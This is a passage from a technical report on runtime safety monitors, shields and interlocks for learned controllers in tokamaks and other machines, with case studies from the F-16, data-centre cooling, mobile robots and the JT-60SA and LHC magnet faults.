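*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) lists further drawbacks. Measurement noise near the edge of the safe region can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly, which wears out actuators. When the command enters the equations linearly, the optimisation is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. Otherwise it can be hard to guarantee an answer within a control cycle. A filter that looks only one step ahead can also steer the system into a state where no command satisfies all the constraints.

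Another option is to blend the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight as danger increases. This avoids abrupt switches, but Jäger and colleagues note that the commands can cancel each other. In the plasma example, an equal mixture of +U and −U cancels to zero, and the plasma drifts away. At 74 per cent of U/γ, the fallback would need 87 per cent of the weight just to stop the drift.

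### Shields for discrete actions

Some controllers choose from a list of actions, such as turning a heating unit on or off. A filter for such a controller is usually called a shield. To build one, engineers start with the set of all states within the limits and remove any state from which every action could lead outside the set. They repeat this until there are no more states to remove. In each remaining state, at least one action keeps the system in the set, and the shield blocks any action that could take it out. The shield can work during training as well as in operation, so the controller can learn without causing the failures it is supposed to avoid.

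Suppose the plasma controller could choose only −U, 0 or +U and had to hold its choice for 0.1 milliseconds. On TCV, a displacement of x would become 1.15x + 0.15u/γ after one cycle. For a plasma above its target, the shield would then work as follows:

| Displacement (% of U/γ) | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| below 74 | −U, 0, +U |
| 74 to 87 | −U, 0 |
| 87 to 100 | −U |

The shield first has to block an action at the same 74 per cent line that came out of the delay calculation. Because the shield checks each action before it takes effect, the learned controller can keep operating beyond that line as long as it chooses safe actions. A Simplex monitor that checks proposed commands has the same advantage over one that checks only the state.

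In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) add a step before the override. If the learned component proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer returns the violated constraint, and the learned component proposes another action. The safety layer uses its own action only if the new proposal also fails. They prove that the chosen action always satisfies the safety constraints, provided that the check never approves an unsafe action, that a safe action always exists, and that the system is operating under the conditions the safety layer was designed for.

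The proof is short because each possible choice has either passed the check or is assumed to be safe. It covers one step at a time. For it to cover a whole journey or pulse, the check must also reject actions that satisfy the constraint now but leave no safe action for the next step. Defining that check requires the recoverable set again.

### What tokamaks use now

Tokamak interlocks are trips, and the quantities they monitor are often much easier to bound than the plasma's position. A voltage V across a superconducting coil of inductance L raises the current at a rate of roughly V/L. If the interlock takes a time τ to act, the current can overshoot the threshold by about Vτ/L, however badly the controller behaves. Because the current doesn't grow exponentially, a fixed margin below the coil's rating is sufficient, which is why a simple threshold was enough on EAST.

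ITER's emergency pulse termination combines a trip with continued control, but while the counters run, no monitor checks whether the plasma is still recoverable. The design therefore guarantees when the interlocks will act, but not what state the plasma will be in then.

Several of the learned-controller experiments kept a conventional controller or loop that could have served as the fallback in a Simplex architecture, but they lacked the monitor that would switch back to it based on the plasma's state. In EXL-50U pulse 20177, such a monitor might have returned control when the oscillations began to grow, rather than when the network's allotted time ended.

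This monitor could start from the jump test that Wai and colleagues describe, which already estimates one edge of the conventional controller's recoverable set. Engineers would then subtract a margin for the delay. They would also have to set the conventional controller's internal state at the moment of the switch, because the integral term of a PID rule may hold errors that accumulated while another controller was running the plasma.

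Besides tracking position, the monitor would have to estimate the growth rate during the pulse, as TCV's proximity controller does, because a learned controller that commands all the coils can change that rate. If γ rose from 1,400 to 2,000 per second, U/γ would fall by 30 per cent even if the plasma had not moved.

None of the papers on these experiments describes a filter based on the plasma's state. The voltage limit on EXL-50U restricts the voltages the network can apply, but not the states it can drive the plasma into. A filter is feasible in principle, because the usual linear model, dx/dt = Ax + Bu, leads to a quadratic program. On TCV, however, the program would have to solve for 19 coil voltages, and the network's calculation was already limited to 50 microseconds per cycle.

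### When the model is wrong or too cautious

The main objection to all three designs is that someone has to supply the safe limits. The guarantee is false if the model behind those limits is too optimistic, and a model that is too cautious makes the safety layer intervene so often that the learned controller is hardly worth having. In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised, Crenshaw (2008) reported that Simplex was difficult to apply, partly because it was unclear which problems it solved.

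Both errors can easily occur in the plasma example. According to Wai and colleagues, rigid plasma models underestimate the growth rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Suppose the monitor is designed for an assumed rate of 1,400 per second, and so switches at 74 per cent of the assumed range, but the true rate is 1.5 times as high. The plasma is then recoverable only up to 67 per cent of that range, so the monitor would act too late even with no delay. It would need to switch at 41 per cent, or at 26 per cent if the true rate were twice as high. Always allowing for the factor of two would be safe, but on a plasma that really did grow at 1,400 per second, the monitor would interrupt the controller at about a third of the displacement it could have allowed.

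A correct model can also lead to an overcautious limit. For example, the fallback u = −2γx reaches full command at half of U/γ. Engineers often simplify the proof by considering only states where the command stays below its maximum. The proven region is then half of the recoverable set, although the same controller, at full command, could also bring the plasma back from the other half. With the 0.1-millisecond delay included, this simplification alone lowers the switching line from 74 to 30 per cent.

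Jäger and colleagues tried to reduce this second kind of caution on a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 metre of a path. The robot's ability to recover depends on how sharply the path curves, so they calculated a separate recoverable set for each range of curvature and had the monitor use only the sets for the path ahead. They also gave the robot two fallback controllers, a slow one with a larger recoverable set and a fast one that returned to the path sooner. Calculating the sets took about 100 minutes for each controller, but the check during operation took an average of 0.03 milliseconds and a maximum of 4.1 milliseconds in a 50-millisecond cycle.

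Jäger and colleagues ran 4,000 simulations using the same equations as the proof and reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each. The robot stayed within its limit in every run. Having two fallbacks brought only a modest gain, letting the monitor wait until the robot was on average 44 centimetres from the path, compared with 39 to 41 for either fallback alone.

The real robot was less predictable because the equations left out effects such as wheel slip. When the monitor looked one step ahead, as the theory allowed, the robot strayed as far as 11 metres. Looking 10 steps ahead still led to three violations in the version with two fallbacks. Only 15 steps, or three-quarters of a second, kept the robot within the limit in every configuration. A longer look-ahead is an effective safety margin, but Jäger and colleagues found its length by trial, so the proof no longer covers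 it. In a final test of three runs, the monitor looked 12 steps ahead and kept a robot with a learned controller within 41 centimetres of the path, intervening only briefly.

In a tokamak, the method would use a set of switching lines for different growth rates. Designers would not always have to assume the fastest growth rate, but protection would depend on a correct estimate of the growth rate at that moment.

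Bansal and colleagues made a safety layer less cautious by letting it use some learned information. The layer used a verified obstacle detector, based on laser range measurements, to brake a simulated car for obstacles the learned system had missed. With an obstacle in the car's own lane, the car crashed in all 10 runs under the learned system alone and in none with the safety layer. With an obstacle in a neighbouring lane, the layer could not determine that braking was unnecessary, and the car completed only 10 per cent of its runs. When the layer could also use the learned system's lane markings, the car completed 70 per cent, still without a collision.

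Being able to ask for a new plan also helped. In a separate simulator, a car that received the obstacle's position in time completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. Bansal and colleagues have not yet tested the two improvements together. All their obstacles were stationary, which makes the recoverable set much simpler than it would be in ordinary traffic.

Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from relying on learned information. Bansal and colleagues argue that it may do so if the information doesn't come from the component being checked, or from anything that component depends on. Lane detection meets this condition because neither it nor obstacle detection uses the other's results. Bansal and colleagues also assume that the lane markings are correct, because the car needs them to drive safely anyway. If both lane detection and obstacle detection fail, this design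 is riskier than a safety layer that uses no learned information. For example, if every fault has a 50 per cent chance of spreading to the next component, the car has a 62.5 per cent chance of failing, compared with 50 per cent under the stricter safety layer and 75 per cent with none.

Their definition of independence is incomplete because it rules out a path from one function to the other but not a common source that feeds both. In their experiment, the lane markings and the obstacle detections came from the same network and the same sensors, so one fault could corrupt both. On HL-3, the learned shape reconstruction would fail even the stated condition, since the controller depends directly on that reconstruction.

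For some systems, nobody can write down equations that include all the dangerous situations. Nesti and colleagues used a Lyapunov ellipsoid for a pendulum, but for a rover they set explicit limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. Such limits are easy to understand and enforce, though without a model of the rover's motion they don't prove that it can always stop in time. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe a similar difficulty in vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose networks. A rule about the distance to a pedestrian works only if some component has correctly recognised the pedestrian and estimated the distance. They propose that such components report their uncertainty and output "unknown" when necessary, and they list writing the specifications as an open problem.

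A different response is to build safety into the learned controller. In *From Uncertain to Safe*, Hu, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a network that plans a whole sequence of commands and predicts a safety score, which must stay below a limit. They compare its predictions with recorded examples it has not seen and use the errors to calculate a margin Q. The true score should lie within Q of the prediction with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate the designers accept. The network must then keep the prediction plus Q below the limit. In simulations of two fluid problems and a tokamak, their method was the only one compared that met every safety constraint.

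This approach needs no explicit recoverable set, but its guarantee is statistical, and no separate layer intervenes when the prediction is wrong. The guarantee also depends on correcting for differences between the recorded examples and the situations the controller creates. The method sets Q to the (1 − α)(1 + 1/n) quantile of the errors in n examples, and this level must not exceed 1. A failure rate α of 5 per cent therefore requires at least 19 examples, and a rate of 0.1 per cent, the upper end of SIL 3, requires at least 999.

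## Results from aircraft, data centres and robots

Most of the evidence on how safety layers perform comes from machines other than tokamaks. The longest record is from a fighter aircraft, where the layer overrides a human pilot rather than a neural network.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they faint in a hard turn or lose track of which way is up. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. In September 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS).

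According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the software predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the software predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the manoeuvre.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list three design rules in order of priority: do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, do not interfere with the mission, and avoid the ground. Avoiding the ground comes last because pilots can switch the system off, and would soon do so if it kept interrupting them. Earlier systems mostly gave warnings, which were prone to false alarms and could not help an unconscious pilot.

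To find out when an automatic pull-up would annoy pilots, the engineers had them fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The result is a "nuisance budget", the time between the moment when pilots would no longer consider a pull-up premature and the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground.

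A simple calculation shows why a fixed altitude would not work as the limit. An aircraft that pulls up at n times gravity from a dive of angle θ, at constant speed v, loses a height of

h = (v²/g) ln[(n − cos θ)/(n − 1)]

At 250 metres per second and 5 g, an aircraft loses 210 metres of height pulling out of a 30-degree dive and 750 metres pulling out of a 60-degree dive. If rolling level takes another second, the totals are about 335 and 970 metres. A single height limit would either interrupt the shallow dive far too early or act too late to save the aircraft in the steep one. The speed and roll time are illustrative, but any such system has to keep recalculating the limits of what it can recover from.

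In December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch said the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system had saved at least 13 airmen and 12 aircraft, according to NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language news report *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Popular Science describes two pilots who fainted over Nevada about six months apart. In one case the system took over at about 2,600 feet.

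These tallies count only successes. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such fatal crashes, but Lyons and colleagues describe that figure as a design aim based on past accidents. The saves alone could not establish the 98 per cent figure, because even if the system had never missed, the 3/n rule used for disruption predictors would put the upper bound on its miss rate at about 25 per cent after 12 successes.

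The tallies also leave out unneeded pull-ups. Edwards Air Force Base reports that since 2010 engineers have adjusted the predictions, recoveries and altitude buffers to reduce unneeded pull-ups and protect against more crashes. In interviews with 15 test pilots, Lyons and colleagues found that avoiding false alarms mattered most for trust. They also warn that pilots could trust the system too much. Two arrows on the pilot's display move together as a pull-up approaches, and a pilot could use them to fly closer to the ground than before. Using the arrows this way would raise the layer's demand rate.

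Many aircraft still lack Auto GCAS. After a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan asked the US Air Force to speed up its installation, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). The US released new flight software for testing in July. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy's Super Hornets and Growlers will get the system too.

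### A version for light aircraft

NASA has developed a similar system for small civil aircraft. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested it for the Cessna 172, a common four-seater, in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*. In simulations of more than 60,000 situations, the system prevented 98.45 per cent of collisions. Many of the failures happened close to stalling speed in very mountainous terrain, where the aircraft has little ability to climb.

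The team replayed more than 8,000 recorded flights from around Van Nuys airport in California through the software to measure how often it would take control without need. It would have done so at least once on 34.05 per cent of the flights. Most of these activations were near airports, where pilots fly towards the ground on purpose, and many came during landing practice or other training. The recordings lacked some of the data the system needs, such as bank angle, so the team had to estimate these values. At least one false activation came from an error in the recorded altitude, so the true rate may be somewhat lower.

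The protection rate is about the same as the F-16's design figure, but few pilots would accept this version. Hook and colleagues conclude that it needs more tuning, although suppressing activations near runways already helps considerably.

### Learned agents on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School can program to fly like other aircraft. Learned agents first flew it in December 2022. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced in April 2024 that the agents had made 21 test flights by September 2023, including practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour.

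Safety pilots on board could switch the agent off. The aircraft's computer also returns control to them if the flight exceeds set limits, such as limits on acceleration. According to DARPA, the pilots never had to use the switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging about the agents, but it is little evidence that the protection works, because nobody needed it at the most demanding moments.

The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. Such rapid changes would be hard to justify if every new agent needed its own proof of safety. The safety pilots and flight limits presumably made the changes acceptable.

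The newest flights use other F-16s, fitted with an autonomy kit called VENOM. Military Embedded Systems' *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA* reports that an AI agent has begun controlling one of them in flight. D'Urso (2026), in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, describes the tests as "human-on-the-loop", meaning a person supervises the agent and can step in.

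### Google's data-centre cooling

Google gave a learned system direct control of cooling in some of its data centres in 2018. Gamble and Gao described the design that year in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. An earlier version had recommended settings since 2016, and operators applied them themselves.

Every five minutes, the newer system collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different actions would affect energy use. The system discarded actions with low-confidence predictions and chose the best remaining action that met a list of constraints written by the operators. The local control system checked that action against its own constraints before carrying it out. Operators could end the learned system's control at any time, and the data centre would return to the rules that had run the cooling before.

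Average energy savings rose from 12 to about 30 per cent over the first nine months. The operators gave up some savings for safety by keeping the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the local checks rejected an action or how often control returned to the ordinary rules, so it is impossible to tell how much the safety layer contributed to safe operation.

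In later work on other buildings, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) reported savings of about 9 and 13 per cent at two commercial sites (*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*).

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two Simplex systems on real hardware, with networks trained in simulation. In the first, a small network balanced a pendulum on a rotating arm. The monitor used the Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx, scaled so that the boundary of the estimated recoverable set was at V = 1. When V reached 1, the monitor switched to a simple linear controller, then returned control to the network once V fell below 0.1.

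In the test shown, a push made the pendulum unstable while the network was controlling it. The fallback stabilised it, and the network resumed control. Timing was tight because a full exchange between the monitor and the network took up to 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond control period.

In theory the monitor should predict the next state, because one bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable set before the next check. Nesti and colleagues left this step out to save computing time, arguing that their estimate of the set was very cautious. They checked points along its boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent and found none from which the fallback would fail, though they acknowledge that such sampling is no guarantee.

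The rover had to drive down a corridor about two metres wide. Its monitor used laser distance measurements to define three zones around obstacles. It capped the speed at 1.5 metres per second in the outer zone and 1 in the middle zone, and stopped the rover in the inner one. A person then had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again.

In the normal run, the monitor never had to act, partly because the network could not command more than 1 metre per second. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In another test, a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave and the monitor repeatedly slowed it down, but the rover reached the end without a stop.

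As a compromise, Nesti and colleagues made the side zones smaller than the front ones, because more cautious zones would have caused many false stops in such a narrow corridor. The side zones were adequate at the network's normal speed, but the tests at the rover's top speed of 3 metres per second covered only obstacles ahead. These tests were single-run demonstrations, so they do not give a failure rate.

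### Injected faults on a mobile robot

Jäger and colleagues provide the counts that most of these cases lack. In their tests on the real robot, they injected steering faults at random moments while it followed circular paths, with the same 1-metre limit as in the simulations. Added up over all fallback controllers and curves, their results are:

| How far the monitor looked ahead | Interventions | Violations of the limit | Largest deviation |
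|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

In a realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, half a second had seemed to be enough. That estimate was close, but not accurate enough to set the margin without a physical test.

At half a second, the team injected at most 90 faults, but the layer intervened 129 times. Either some faults caused more than one intervention, or the layer sometimes acted when there was no fault. One false alarm came from a sudden jump in the planned path.

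Even the last row is limited evidence. Seventy interventions without a violation put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 4 per cent, assuming the interventions were independent. These tests used a conventional controller with artificial faults. The learned controller's three runs on an outdoor course add only three interventions, none longer than about a second. Jäger and colleagues left out further interventions at the start and end of each run, attributing them to jumps in the data.

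### When the limit does not cover the fault

The layers above can enforce only the limits that someone has written down. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested this only in simulation, by giving a car faulty instructions that were safe to drive but would make it fail its task, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area.

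A Simplex layer that checked for collisions and unsafe driving detected none of these faults in 108 runs. The car completed its task in 44 per cent of runs, the same as with no layer. A monitor that checked whether the car was breaking the rules of its task detected 41 per cent of the faults, but the success rate stayed at 44 per cent because the monitor usually acted too late. Predicting whether each instruction would leave the task achievable raised the success rate to 73 per cent, though the car still entered restricted areas in 15 per cent of runs, down from 31 per cent.

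Tsai and Hariri could write these extra limits because the simulated task had a fixed list of checkpoints and a known budget. The Simplex layer had worked as intended, but it had no information about the task, so better hardware or a faster switch would not have helped.

### ASTM F3269 and the aviation regulators

The standards organisation ASTM publishes a practice for this kind of design in aviation, F3269. The first version, in 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems in general. The practice follows the same pattern as Simplex, with a complex function (such as a learned controller), a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. It also includes an input manager, which checks the data that the protection relies on.

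Engineers must show that every part except the complex function is reliable enough for the hazard involved. Hook and colleagues describe their ground-collision system using this architecture, with several climbing manoeuvres as the recovery functions. The practice covers how to arrange the parts, but engineers still have to find the right limits and prove that the recovery works.

Regulators have not yet turned this into a general route for certifying learned functions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist or work alongside a person, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. A roadmap published the same year by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates systems that finish learning before use from those that continue to learn in service. The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE are still developing a joint process standard for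 airborne AI.

Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, argue that these documents share a pattern in which a learned component sits behind an independent monitor, with hard limits and human supervision. Their abstract says that aviation guidance "now requires" such a pattern. That is too strong for concept papers, a roadmap and an unfinished standard, and they acknowledge in the text that the documents do not form a single certification regime. They also work for a company that builds systems on this pattern. A recent example supports their argument better. In September 2026, the FAA introduced an airspace management system that uses AI, and human controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

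### What the successful cases have in common

The table compares the layers that have run on real machines.

| Machine | Who can override whom | Limit | When the layer acted | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | Auto GCAS over the pilot, who can override it in turn | Predicted path and terrain | 12 saves; unneeded pull-ups not in the tally | Not in the tally |
| X-62A | Safety pilot and aircraft computer over the agent | Flight limits and the pilot's judgement | Pilots never used the switch in the dogfights | None announced |
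| Data centres | Local controls and operators over the network | Operators' constraints on the cooling | Not reported | Not reported |
| Pendulum (Nesti and colleagues) | Monitor over the network | Edge of the estimated recoverable set | After a push | None in the run shown |
| Rover (Nesti and colleagues) | Monitor over the network | Distance to obstacles | Thrown box, doubled speed | None in the runs shown |
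| Mobile robot (Jäger and colleagues) | Monitor over the main controller | 1 m from the path | 70 times at the longest look-ahead | None at that setting, 66 at shorter ones |

Each machine has a limit on a quantity that sensors can measure without relying on the learned controller: height above terrain for the aircraft, temperature for the data centre and distance to a wall for the robot. These quantities mean the same thing whatever the controller's task. But some readings can be dangerous or normal depending on the situation, such as low height when a Cessna descends towards a runway. The safety layer then needs more information, or it will interfere too often.

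These machines also have a known safe fallback. An F-16 can pull up into open sky, a rover can stop, and a data centre can return to the rules it used before. A tokamak at full current has no equally harmless fallback, although switching to a conventional controller can provide one while the plasma is still recoverable.

Finally, the safety layer has enough time to act. The cooling system made a decision every five minutes, and the F-16 has seconds, while the fastest TCV plasma allows about half a millisecond. Designers can sometimes create time by restricting normal operation, as Bansal and colleagues do for a simulated car. Their verified detector is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x only if the obstacle is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Detection of small obstacles is therefore guaranteed only at close range, which limits the speed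 from which the car can always stop in time.

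## What makes separate layers fail together

A safety layer can have its own computers, cables and staff and still fail at the same time as the controller it guards. When a single fault disables both, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Nuclear and chemical plants have long had rules on separation to make such failures rare, but the rules don't require complete separation.

### Where the rule of separation comes from

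The US version is Criterion 24 of the *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, which date from 1971 and form part of the Code of Federal Regulations. Designers must separate protection from control far enough that what remains of the protection system still meets every requirement for reliability, redundancy and independence after any single failure in the control system or in a protection component that both systems use.

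Protection and control can therefore share a sensor if there are enough others. Suppose four sensors measure a reactor's power and one of them also feeds the controller. If that sensor fails, the protection system still has three, and a two-out-of-three vote can trip the reactor even if another fails. With only three sensors in total, the same two failures would leave one, which is too few because the vote requires two.

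Neighbouring criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations require protection systems to handle any single malfunction of the reactivity controls, and to fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state if they lose power. Designers must also use different kinds of components where practical. But the introduction to the criteria states that they are incomplete, and lists among the open matters the "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements", which fairly describes common-cause failure.

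How strictly the rule applies depends on the stakes. In its guidance, the US nuclear regulator (NRC) assumes that most research reactors and other non-power reactors can be acceptably safe without separating protection from other subsystems. In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting designers deviate from the general criteria without a formal exemption, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

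For refineries and chemical plants, the equivalent standard is IEC 61511. Its 2003 edition (IEC, 2003) requires a control system that does not itself meet the standard to be separate enough that it cannot compromise the safety functions. The control and safety systems may exchange information and share a sensor or valve. If a failure of the shared device would both upset the process and disable the protection, the designers must show that the overall risk is acceptable before sharing it.

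Some plants run the control and safety programs on the same processor. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, notes that software tools can help keep the programs separate, but that sharing a processor makes their independence harder to demonstrate. ITER avoids this problem by using separate processors, so its weak points are more likely to be the sensors and actuators.

### How shared failures add up

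Suppose two layers each fail once in 100 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands. Now suppose that a fraction β of each layer's failures comes from causes that disable both. With p as the failure probability of one layer, the probability that both fail is

P = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

For p = 0.01 and β = 5 per cent, the shared causes contribute 5 failures in 10,000 demands and the independent ones 0.9, which makes about 6 in total. A third layer with the same weakness would hardly help:

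| Share of failures in common | Two layers, failures per 10,000 demands | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 10.8 | 10.0 |

Once a system has two layers, reducing β helps more than adding equipment. But nobody can measure β directly for a new system because joint failures are too rare, so engineers usually estimate it from checklists and experience with similar equipment.

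Identical software is a particular concern. EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, describes software common-cause failure as an unsettled technical and regulatory issue, because one error can disable every system built on the same components. Grosvenor and colleagues cite nuclear operating experience in which such errors were the main common-cause concern and diverse designs were the established defence. Bansal and colleagues warn that copying a learned component does not protect against faults in its design, and recommend different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. Two networks trained on the same pulses could easily misjudge the same unfamiliar plasma.

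IEC 61511 also limits how much designers may rely on the ordinary controller. If the controller does not meet the standard, they may not assume a dangerous failure rate lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about once in 11 years. If they count it as a protective layer, they must credit it with less than a tenfold reduction in risk. *Control systems*, guidance from the British safety regulator HSE, gives human operators little more credit. It typically assumes that an operator fails to take the right action once in 10 demands, and at best once in 100.

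### How the controller changes the demand rate

The reliability of an interlock does not by itself determine how often the machine suffers damage. For rare demands,

damage rate = demand rate × probability of failure per demand

An interlock that fails once in 1,000 demands allows damage once in 1,000 years if the machine needs it once a year. If a new controller runs closer to the limits and causes ten demands a year, the same calculation gives damage once in 100 years, even though nobody has changed the interlock. Good performance can hide this, because a learned controller might track its targets more accurately than the old one and still make the machine less safe.

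The formula breaks down when demands become frequent. Suppose the interlock develops hidden faults at a rate λ, and engineers find and repair them in a test every T years. On average a fault stays hidden for half the test interval, so the probability of failure per demand is about λT/2. But the machine can suffer damage only if a demand arrives before the next test. At a demand rate D, the damage rate is

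λ[1 − (1 − exp(−DT))/(DT)]

For small DT, this reduces to the simple formula DλT/2. For large DT, it approaches λ, because a demand almost always occurs before anyone finds the hidden fault. The table uses a rate of one hidden fault in 500 years and a yearly test.

| Demands per year | Damage by the simple formula | Damage by the full formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | once in 10,000 years | once in 10,300 years |
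| 1 | once in 1,000 years | once in 1,360 years |
| 10 | once in 100 years | once in 556 years |
| 100 | once in 10 years | once in 505 years |

This is why the standards rate frequently used functions by dangerous failures per hour. At 100 demands a year, a yearly test does almost nothing to reduce the damage rate. Only a more reliable interlock or continuous self-testing would reduce it. A tokamak can easily reach this demand rate. If one pulse in ten disrupts, 1,000 pulses a year produce 100 demands on the disruption mitigation system.

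The ceiling at λ applies only to faults that stay in the equipment until someone repairs them. A learned predictor that misses a disruption has no broken part to repair, and it can miss the next one too. For such failures, the damage keeps rising in proportion to the demand rate.

### Shared sensors

Sharing a sensor between control and protection is worse than the calculation with β suggests, because the sensor's failure also creates the demand on the protection. IEC 61511 explains that the protection may then be unable to respond to a demand that arises immediately. Suppose a position sensor fails dangerously once in 50 years and the controller then drives the plasma towards the wall. A separate protection layer that fails once in 100 demands would fail to stop the plasma once in 5,000 years. If the protection reads the same sensor, it would fail to stop the plasma once in 50 years.

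The fault can also be a small, steady error, such as the offset that Sorokin and colleagues suspected in DIII-D's magnetic readings. A monitor that used the same readings without a correction would share the error.

### The JT-60SA coil fault

Protective sensors can introduce a weakness, as they did at JT-60SA, a superconducting tokamak in Japan about half the size of ITER. On 9 March 2021, the team was testing one of its poloidal field coils at about 5,000 volts. Di Pietro (2021), in *JT-60SA*, reported six days later that the supply current had surged and that an interlock in the power supply had cut it off at 5,000 amperes. The coil had been carrying only 350 amperes, according to Davis (2022), in *Status Update*.

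*Lessons Learned From EF1 Electrical Short Incident During JT-60SA Integrated Commissioning Test* reports that arcs between electrical ground and the joints at both of the coil's terminals gave the current a path around the coil. The arcs melted holes in the joints, and helium leaked into the cryostat. Pressure in this vacuum vessel, which insulates the cold magnets, rose from 0.001 to 7,000 pascals. Safety disks on the helium lines burst as designed and released gas into the hall.

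JT-60SA's *Integrated Commissioning Status on 09.07.2021* (2021) traced the arc to weak insulation where a quench-detection cable emerged from the joint. This cable, installed to protect the coil, had created the gap in its insulation. The overcurrent interlock worked, but it responded to a surge that the short circuit had already caused, so it could only limit the damage. A pressure interlock would not have acted earlier, since Davis reports that no one detected a loss of vacuum before the arc. The exact mechanism was still unknown in September 2022.

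The fault was also a maintenance and workmanship problem. Fusion for Energy's *Team spirit, resilience, and adaptability key to JT-60SA repairs* attributes the short circuit to places where workers had applied insulation by hand, and reports that 90 places needed repair. All of them had gone through a similar process, so they could share a weakness that redundant detectors would not remove. A leak could then expose several at once, because low-pressure helium conducts a discharge much more readily than a good vacuum does.

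After the accident, the project reinforced the joints and decided to avoid unnecessary high voltage to reduce the opportunities for an arc. *Recent progress of JT-60SA project toward plasma operation* lists immediate de-energisation as a third measure. Of the three, only de-energisation requires more of the protection layer.

Recovery can depend on shared utilities even when the trip itself does not. In the days after the fault, a planned power cut from 13 to 15 March left the cooling plant and the normal instruments without electricity, and staff had to monitor the warming magnets with battery-powered equipment.

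### Shared models and the LHC accident

Two layers with separate hardware can still fail together if their designers made the same wrong assumption about the hazard. This happened at the Large Hadron Collider in September 2008, during magnet tests without a beam. Schmidt's *Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Large Research Instruments* describes how a defective connection between magnets opened the circuit and caused an arc. The escaping helium produced a pressure wave that damaged about 600 metres of the machine. CERN repaired 53 magnets and ran the accelerator at reduced energy until 2013.

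The quench detectors watched mainly for trouble inside the magnets, and no magnet had quenched when the connection began to fail. CERN's investigation put the resistance of the faulty joint at about 220 billionths of an ohm. At the 8,700 amperes then flowing, that gives

V = IR ≈ 0.002 volts

The detector for the conductors between magnets had a threshold of about 1 volt, which was so high that the joint was already in thermal runaway when the voltage reached it. The power supply tripped within about half a second of the first abnormal reading, but that did not remove the energy stored in the magnets, and the arc pierced the helium enclosure within a second.

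The next layer was the pressure-relief valves, which needed no signal from the detectors. Their designers had allowed for a helium release of about 2 kilograms per second, but the actual flow was about ten times that. The detectors and valves shared no components, yet both were inadequate because the hazard analysis had underestimated what a bad joint could do. CERN later added joint detectors with a threshold of about 0.3 millivolts and increased the relief capacity.

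A learned controller and its monitor can share a model in the same way. If engineers train the network in a simulator that underestimates the plasma's growth rate, and use the same simulator to calculate the recoverable set, the network will take the plasma into states from which it can't be recovered, and the monitor will allow it. Testing both in that simulator would not reveal the error.

### Wrong limits and bypasses

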